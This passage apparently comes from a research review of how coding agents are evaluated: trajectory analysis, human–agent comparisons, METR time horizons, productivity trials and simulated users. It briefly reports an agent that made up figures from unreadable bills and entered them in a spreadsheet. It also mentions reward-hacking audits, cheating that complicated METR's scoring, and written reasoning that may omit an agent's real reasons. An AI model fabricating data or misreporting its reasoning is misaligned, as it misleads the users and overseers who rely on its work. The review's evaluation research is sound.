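The parser makes a fair number of mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions and used a label as the reference when at least five models agreed on it. No person checked these labels. The parser disagreed with 17.6% of the reference labels for the action's main category, 23.0% of those for the kind of file, and 31.2% of those for the type of edit. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the error rate on ordinary commands may be lower.

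Parser errors could create some of the measured differences between models. On one task, Sol made all its edits through short Python scripts, while Opus made none that way. If the parser misreads one style more often than the other, part of the measured difference in behaviour will be parser error. Comparing a system with itself can't reveal this, because both halves of the comparison use the same style.

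### How the setup changes working style

The harness affects how a model works as well as how it scores. The table shows what share of two models' edits and file reads used each method, first in a harness built around a shell and then in their developers' own harnesses.

| Model and harness | Edits with a built-in tool | Edits with Python scripts | Reads with a built-in tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, shell | 37.0% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
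| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5, shell | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Reasoning effort changes an agent's mix of actions. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8 from low to xhigh effort in Claude Code, its average number of actions rose from 31 to 54. Searching and reading accounted for more than half of the increase, while the number of test runs barely changed. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. An evaluator who ran only the low setting might conclude that Opus 4.8 rarely reviews its changes.

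The study shows that agents with equal scores can work differently. None of its 143,209 trajectories comes from a person, so it can't show whether 67 actions or 12 is closer to what a developer would do.

### Recording people and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, directly compares people and agents on 16 office tasks. Three freelancers and four agents attempted each task, producing 48 human and 64 agent sessions. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents work. Only four tasks were engineering, and these involved work such as measuring test coverage and troubleshooting a development setup rather than fixing reported bugs.

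The researchers first turned each recording into a list of steps. A program cut the recording wherever the screen changed a lot. A language model then merged the pieces that belonged together and named the goal of each step. For each pair of workers, a model matched steps with the same purpose, and people corrected the matches. The two measures are

matching steps = (steps with a match, in both workflows) / (all steps in both workflows)

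order preservation = (matches that keep their order) / (all matches).

Suppose a developer finds the export code, reproduces the crash, edits the code, runs the tests and updates the documentation. An agent reproduces the crash, finds the code, edits it and runs the tests. Four steps in each workflow have a match, so 8 of the 9 steps across both workflows match, or 89%. If we draw a line between each pair of matching steps, the lines for finding the code and reproducing the crash cross each other, and the other two lines don't cross any. Order preservation is therefore 2 of 4, or 50%.

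The headline result is that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps and kept 99.8% of the matches in order. But the appendix has a lower figure for all pairs of a person and an agent:

| Workers compared | Matching steps |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| A person and an agent, all pairs | about 75% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that reached the end of the task | 84.4% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |

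The 83.0% matches the simple average of the study's figures for five kinds of work, which range from 72.1% for design to 90.0% for engineering. The paper doesn't explain why this average is so much higher than the figure for all pairs. Part of the gap may come from agents that got stuck, because a workflow that stops early has no steps to match a person's later ones.

The match also depends on how broad the steps are. Agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, even to make slides or a logo, while people mostly used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. When Wang, Shao and colleagues divided the matching steps into finer ones, the agents matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also wrote programs and 7.1% of those taken by people who didn't. Developers write programs too, so this difference between agents and people should be smaller in coding.

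Counts of individual actions aren't comparable between humans and agents in this study. The average human session had 981 actions, down from 5,831 before the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, and the average agent session had 34. A person's action might be typing a short phrase, while an agent's might be writing an entire file. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers also had to infer the actions from the explanations and screenshots that the products displayed. The finding that agents took 96.6% fewer actions is therefore mostly a result of how the researchers recorded actions.

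*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that how closely agents resemble people depends on the level of detail. The study compared 16 people and two agents on 30 desktop tasks, none of which involved coding, and scored how similar two workers' recurring patterns of actions were. At the level of clicks and key presses, sighted people scored 86.2 against one another, while an agent using a mouse and keyboard scored only 42.8 against them. At the level of methods, such as opening or editing a file, the people scored 76.8 and the agent 73.5.

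The agents in that study also skipped some things people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. The sighted people pursued 86 distinct goals and the agent 45, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the eight people had many more sessions than the one agent in which to do something unusual.

A study that compares agents with people should describe the people as carefully as the agents. About a quarter of the human sessions that Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded involved AI tools. When people handed a whole task to AI, their workflows matched those of people working without AI only 40.3% of the time. By this measure, the agents worked more like people without AI than these people did, although the 40.3% figure seems to come from only about three sessions.

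### What developers do in their editors

A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), recorded 1,246 professional developers working on their own projects for three days. The developers installed an extension for the editor VS Code that logged about 4.63 million events of eight types, such as edits, terminal commands and cursor movements.

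Cursor movements and text selections made up about 40% of the events, and switching views made up another 13%. Editing made up a smaller share than either. These are shares of events, not time, and a single click in a file can count as an event. But they fit the common observation that developers read and look around a lot before they change anything.

For each developer's record, Li and colleagues had a language model write a simulated one. They gave the model the developer's background and experience, and required a record of the same length with the same types of event. The simulated records still consisted mostly of editing and navigation. Events in them were about a second apart, whereas real developers alternated between rapid bursts and pauses of tens of seconds.

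The simulations also left out much of the exploration. In one real record, a developer fixing a crash in a login function opened a settings file and the project's README, went back to the code, made an edit, undid it and tried another. After a test failed, the developer edited the code again and reran the tests. A simulated developer adding retry logic to another program opened the right file, made two edits, added a test and ran it. The tasks differ, so these examples illustrate the contrast but can't be used to measure it.

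The simulated records are a model's descriptions of sessions, not trajectories of an agent working on code, so they don't show that coding agents fail to explore. At xhigh effort, about half of Claude Opus 4.8's actions were searches and reads. The study does show that evaluators comparing agents with developers can't substitute a model's description of developer behavior for data from real developers.

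None of these studies recorded developers and current coding agents working on the same repository issues. An evaluator could do so by giving both the same containers and logging their commands with the same parser. At least two developers should attempt each issue, because an agent may differ from a person no more than two people differ from each other. The evaluator should also report which AI tools the developers could use, and compare the developers and agents at more than one level of detail.

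### From similar steps to similar thinking

An agent might take exactly the same steps as a developer but reason differently. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) draws on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Matching trajectories fall between the two, since a trajectory includes intermediate actions but not the process that chose them.

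An agent that remembers a Django fix from training can still search the code, reproduce the bug and run the tests, so its trajectory may look like that of a developer who worked out the answer. Step labels can hide even larger differences. In one of Wang, Shao and colleagues' tasks, an agent couldn't read the figures on some scanned bills, so it made up numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet. The automatic labelling still described the step as extracting data from receipts, which is what a person would have done.

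Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 experiments, is a similar case from psychology. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that it often still does so when researchers remove the task's instructions or make them misleading. People rely on those instructions, so Centaur probably reaches the same choices in another way.

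An agent's written reasoning can't settle the question, because it is often an unreliable record of what produced the answer. It is more informative on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study of three agents in which the stated thought and the next action disagreed in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. This suggests that agents usually do what they write, but their actual reasons may still be missing from what they wrote.

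Working out a person's aims from their actions is difficult. When Li and colleagues asked seven models what a developer was trying to do, the best model was right 13.6% of the time using only the editor record. The best agent, which could also search the repository, was right 35.6% of the time. Some of these failures are due to the models' limits, but the same few actions can also fit several aims.

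It is also risky to infer from different steps that agents and developers think differently. Claude Opus 4.7 edits files differently in Claude Code than in a shell, although it is the same model. Stronger evidence of a difference between people and agents comes from an experiment by Rmus and colleagues, which Richardson and colleagues describe. People and AI agents did thirty cognitive tasks, and measures of how they worked distinguished them even on tasks where they performed equally well.

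Richardson and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to add new information partway through a task and check whether the solver revises its approach. For coding, an evaluator could introduce a test result that contradicts the solver's explanation of the bug, then compare how developers and agents respond. Similar responses to many such changes would be better evidence that agents and developers reason alike than similar steps in ordinary runs would be.

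### Diagnosis, review and prediction

Process evidence can show where a run went wrong, even if agents think nothing like people. *What Resolve Rate Hides* compared failed runs with successful runs on the same tasks. When the failed run worked on a different function, the difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the end. Someone investigating the failure can start there, although the difference may not have caused it.

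Trajectories can also help reviewers choose which passing patches to check. They are the main evidence in audits for reward hacking, and they can reveal less deliberate problems. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research on "lucky passes", in which an agent reaches a passing patch through fragile trial and error.

Failure is hard to predict from the length of a run. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that successful runs tend to be shorter. *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents and found that every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 compared with 39.6. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which makes length look like a sign of failure. Stopping long runs early would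 cut off some agents that were about to succeed.

The 19 agents' first steps were more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to resolve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) reports a related pattern: when SWE-agent succeeded, it had usually run code to support a proposed fix before editing. But some of the agents that edited immediately used old models, such as Claude 3 Opus, so weaker models could explain both the early edits and the failures. Telling an agent to wait might not help, just as telling GPT-5.2 to write tests didn't raise its resolve rate.

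Individual warning signs are usually weak predictors of failure. *What Resolve Rate Hides* defines a search loop as at least ten searches or reads in a row with no edit or test between them. Such loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Since 27% of all runs failed, this means about 34% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. That difference can help a team decide which runs to review first, but stopping every run with a loop would end about two successful runs for each failing one.

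## Comparing agents with developers on working time

METR rates how hard a task is by how long skilled people take to finish it, whereas action counts don't measure difficulty. An agent's time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the agent works for two hours.

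A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a second or two, and the longest about 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each agent:

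log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(log *h* − log *t*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time | Successful attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
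|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve each time the human time doubles, so *β* is 1, and the 50% horizon is 2 hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup> = 4 gives *t* = *h*/4<sup>1/*β*</sup>, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

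An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In March 2026 METR reported that reasonable alternatives to this curve lower recent models'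 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

### Horizons in 2026

When Kwa and colleagues published their study, the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally and points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

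The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it solves. In January 2026 METR had expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But only five took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements "above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". A month later METR said that none of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR scored cheating, was a robust measurement.

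Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones with estimated human times. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

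Agents did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The work-week figure therefore doesn't cover everything a developer does in a week.

Horizons on real work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a different index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's results. Kwa and colleagues had already found that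 agents do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those where mistakes are hard to undo or the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, success was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point on a 16-point messiness scale.

### Who set the human times

METR hired skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom had attended highly ranked universities. They received the same instructions as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. They hadn't worked on the code before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

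Developers work much faster in code they know well. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from one of METR's own repositories and compared their times with those of the maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Three models from 2024 attempted the same issue 30 times in all and never completed it. Across all the issues, the models' success rate was roughly what would be expected from the contractors' times, and lower than would be expected from the maintainers' times. The issues were few and came from one repository, so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere, but a two-hour horizon clearly doesn't mean that a model can do work that takes a maintainer two hours.

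METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, leaving out failed attempts. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours and a third gives up after 6, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which understates agents' horizons. But many people failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or METR's pay scheme, which made it worthwhile to give up early and try another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task.

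Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks in the original suite rather than measuring them. In the expanded suite, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, so the horizons of the strongest agents depend mostly on estimates.

Time estimates can be far off. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the difference again comes from familiarity with the code, because the annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with it.

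### What a twofold error does to the horizon

The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. If people needed half the recorded time on every task, the agent in the example would have a 50% horizon of 1 hour instead of 2 and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes instead of 30, even though it had solved the same tasks.

An error in the recorded times of only the long tasks can move the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. Suppose the tasks recorded as 4 and 8 hours really take people 8 and 16. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to about 2.6 hours but lowers the 80% horizon to about 24 minutes, because the curve is now less steep. Mistakes in the estimated times of long tasks can therefore change an agent's apparent reliability on short ones.

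*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the trend's slope. For example, a twofold error only shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by one doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope.

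Time horizons are therefore better for tracking progress on one set of tasks than for stating how many hours of a particular developer's work an agent can do.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affect developers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

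METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the real effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

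Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to 30 minutes each. AI would save 6 of the 20 hours, or 30%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI.

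METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, and estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

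Surveying developers is easier than running a trial but may not be more accurate, since the developers' own estimates in the first trial were so wrong. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

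### Why a solved task may save no time

The horizon describes what an agent can finish alone, while the trials measured how long developers took when they could use AI. A developer who hands a task to an agent still has to write the request and check the result, and may have to do the work anyway if the agent fails. If the task would take the developer a time *t* alone, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the request and the check take *s* and *r*, then on average

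time saved = *pt* − (*s* + *r*).

Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon gets a task that would take METR's contractors two hours, so *p* is 50%. Writing the request takes 5 minutes and checking the patch takes 10. A contractor who uses the agent saves 60 − 15 = 45 minutes on average. A maintainer who is ten times as fast would need only 12 minutes without the agent, and would spend 15 minutes using it to save an average of 6. Even an agent that always succeeded would slow this maintainer down. The developers in the 2025 trial also knew their projects well, which may be one reason AI didn't help them.

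In this formula, *p* has to be the chance that the developer accepts the patch. Using the resolve rate instead would overstate the savings, because maintainers in METR's review rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The formula can also understate what an agent is worth. A failed attempt may still locate the bug, and a developer can run several agents at once or give them tasks that nobody would otherwise do. The time for a single task doesn't reflect these benefits, so a team that wants to know whether agents increase its output has to measure that output as well.

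Measuring time saved requires an experiment on developers. METR is considering three new designs:

- A shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, would make it easier for developers to accept working without AI.
- Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks. But more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect.

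## Evaluating agents that receive feedback from a user

Developers who work with an agent usually send it several messages per task. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. They sent an average of 8.2 prompts per issue, and about half of their requests for code were to revise something the agent had already written.

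A single-attempt benchmark leaves out the exchange between user and agent, including corrections and revisions after review. When auditors find an unclear request in a benchmark, they repair or discard the task, but in ordinary work the agent has to notice what is missing and ask. Two agents can also produce the same patch even if one needed a single message from the user and the other needed ten.

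Having developers work with every agent would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the role of the developer.

### Building a simulated user from recorded sessions

Some developers publish recordings of their sessions with coding agents. An evaluator can restore the repository to its state at the start of a session and give a new agent the developer's first message. But the evaluator can't simply resend the later messages, because each one was a reply to what the original agent had done. For example, the developer may have asked the original agent to undo a commit that the new agent never made.

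*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) contains 109 tasks built from 11,260 recorded sessions. For each task, a user simulator has a description of what the developer wanted and of the situation that led to each of the developer's later messages. After every turn, the simulator reads a summary of the agent's work. It sends a message if one of those situations has come up, and otherwise lets the agent continue. The coding agent sees only the messages.

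Other simulators are not based on a particular developer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) adapts existing benchmark tasks and gives its simulated user a persona and a list of requirements to reveal gradually. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four personas based on real interactions.

Wu and colleagues also measure how much correcting an agent needs:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something is wrong.

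Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of attempts and needed 1.38 corrections per task by this measure, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success rate and corrections per task was −0.92. The two measures overlap because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the simulator more to correct. The correction count added little to the ranking here, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied on both measures.

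### SWE-WhatIf

A simulator that follows a script of recorded messages may have no suitable reply when a new agent takes a different path. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore models the reasons behind the messages. For each thing the developer wanted (an "intent"), a language model records the criteria for accepting the work and any condition that led the developer to ask for it or give it up.

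In one session, a developer wanted the command `entire explain` to print its help text when someone typed an argument without a flag. The developer also wanted the patch put on a separate branch and reviewed. The review suggested adding a short hint to explain why the help text appears, which the developer then requested. The hint is a separate intent that applies only if a review suggests it.

After each agent turn, the simulator takes three steps:

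1. A language model judges the agent's work against the criteria and conditions.
2. A program updates the status of each intent. An intent stays blocked until its conditions are met, and the simulator abandons one that makes no progress for four turns.
3. A language model chooses what to ask for next and writes the message in the developer's style.

The new agent suggested a hint in its review in only one of two replays of this session, so the simulated user asked for a hint in that replay but not in the other.

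Kim and colleagues score a replay by the share of the developer's goals that the agent met, *s*, adjusted for the number of follow-up messages in the real session and in the simulation:

score = *s* × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1).

If an agent meets 80% of the goals after 3 follow-ups and the real developer sent 5, its score is 80% × 6/4 = 120%.

Three tests compared four user simulators on 89 recorded sessions. In the first, each simulator wrote replies at points where the developer had replied, and a language model rated how similar the two were. The second test repeated this with reworded sessions. The third replayed every session with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat actions the developer had objected to and one instructed to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the version that avoids those actions should score higher.

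| Simulator | Similarity, original sessions (0–100) | Similarity, reworded sessions (0–100) | Careful agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of goals | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT, adapted | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above 50%, but in 52% of its replays the simulated user asked for work that the developer had never requested, and in 33% it asked for something too early. SWE-Together's main fault was passivity. In 96% of its replays, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in.

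Kim and colleagues then used SWE-WhatIf to compare five models on 58 tasks. The last two columns separate tasks by whether any of the developer's requests depended on an event during the work, such as a failed test.

| Model | Goals met | Follow-up messages | Score | Score, no such requests | Score, some such requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
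| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 | 70.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 | 86.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 63.0 |

GPT-6 Sol also did best when the first message was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best when it was brief. The best agent may therefore depend on how a developer works. But each model attempted each task only once, and the groups had 23 to 35 tasks, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

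SWE-WhatIf's overall ranking agreed better with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, than SWE-Together's did (a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.60). With only five models, this gap amounts to one pair, since SWE-WhatIf ordered one pair differently from Agent Arena and SWE-Together ordered two pairs differently.

In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents watched replays of their own sessions with three unnamed agents. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking of the agents, and 12 said a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. The replays lasted at most three turns and ran without the project's software dependencies, which may have hidden the advantages of the larger models. The participants said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

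### Checking a simulator against real people

A simulator can be wrong about what to say or when to say it, so an evaluator should check each separately.

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, gave their simulator a summary of the requirements in a developer's messages, then used a language model to compare its follow-ups with the real ones. The requirements matched exactly in 59.65% of cases, partly in 29.82% and not at all in 10.53%. This is an easy test, because the summary came from the same messages that the simulator's follow-ups were compared with. It also covers only the 171 replays in which both the developer and the simulator followed up. The simulator sent no follow-up in about 72% of the replays in the main comparison, and the match rates don't show whether it should have sent one.

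In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) also tested whether their simulated user corrected the agent at the right moments. They took 790 moments from five AI researchers' sessions with agents. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of them. The simulator issued a correction at 95% of those 357 moments and wrongly issued one at 6% of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real corrections it found with the share of its own corrections that were warranted, was 0.906. But it identified the specific preference behind a correction only 66.8% of the time. For example, it might ask for more tests when the researcher had wanted the debugging files removed.

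Corrections are probably rarer in ordinary sessions than in this sample, where they made up 45% of the moments. If one moment in ten needed a correction, the same simulator would issue 95 warranted corrections and 54 unwarranted ones per 1,000 moments. An evaluator should therefore test a simulator on whole sessions too.

People may not notice that a session is simulated. In a test by Wu and colleagues, four people compared pairs of sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, its accuracy was 48 points from chance (out of a possible 50) for SWE-Together's simulator and 25 points from chance for SWE-WhatIf's. The two tests used different replays, but the contrast suggests that sounding human to a few reviewers is weak evidence that a simulator behaves like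 a particular developer.

### How a talkative simulator inflates a score

Suppose a client asks for a way to export customers but leaves out three requirements: skip closed accounts, separate the columns with semicolons, and show a missing surname as a dash. The hidden tests check all three. Agent A asks about each one, while Agent B asks only which customers to include.

| Simulated client's reply to agent B | Agent A | Agent B |
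|---|---|---|
| "Skip closed accounts." | Passes | Fails |
| "Skip closed accounts, use semicolons, and show missing surnames as a dash." | Passes | Passes |

With the second reply, agent B gets credit for two questions it never asked, and the benchmark can no longer tell the agents apart.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect could be. Its 100 tasks come from paid software jobs on the freelance site Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of them when it could not ask questions, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. A client that gave every requirement in answer to the first question could therefore raise the model's score by about 26 points.

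To prevent this, Li and colleagues had another model review each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. The reviewer sent back at least one draft for 561 of 4,418 questions. For those 561 questions, 53.5% of the first drafts were factually wrong, compared with 10.4% of the final replies.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

The nine models in *SWE-Clar* stopped asking the client questions too soon. When they started coding, they had complete answers on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. Some of the missing answers are explained by the client's instructions not to volunteer information. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

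Letting agents ask questions throughout the work lowered their pass rates. When GPT-5.6 Luna could alternate between asking and coding, its pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. They tested only these two small models, so stronger models may do better.

Asking more questions isn't always better, because each one takes up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask relevant questions that users could answer. The model reached about the same success rate as GPT-5 (36.8%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change what the code does. It found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model.

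None of this shows how often agents ask without being told to. The prompt in *SWE-Clar* requires the agent to clarify important details, and *ClarEval* (2026), which removes details from clear coding problems, tells agents to ask when a request is ambiguous. To test whether an agent asks on its own, an evaluator should leave that instruction out. Some of the requests should also be complete, because otherwise an agent that always asks would look perfect.

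### Whether agents keep to a correction

Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents follow earlier corrections in new tasks. They collected 142 cases in which one person objected to something an agent had done during about two months of sessions. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deletes its debugging files before finishing. The table shows results averaged over six models.

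| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by a standard tool | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All of the person's rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with an automatic check of the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents that had the right rule in their prompt still broke it almost half the time. The rates reflect one person's preferences and may differ for other people. Zhou and colleagues also developed the checking system that did best.

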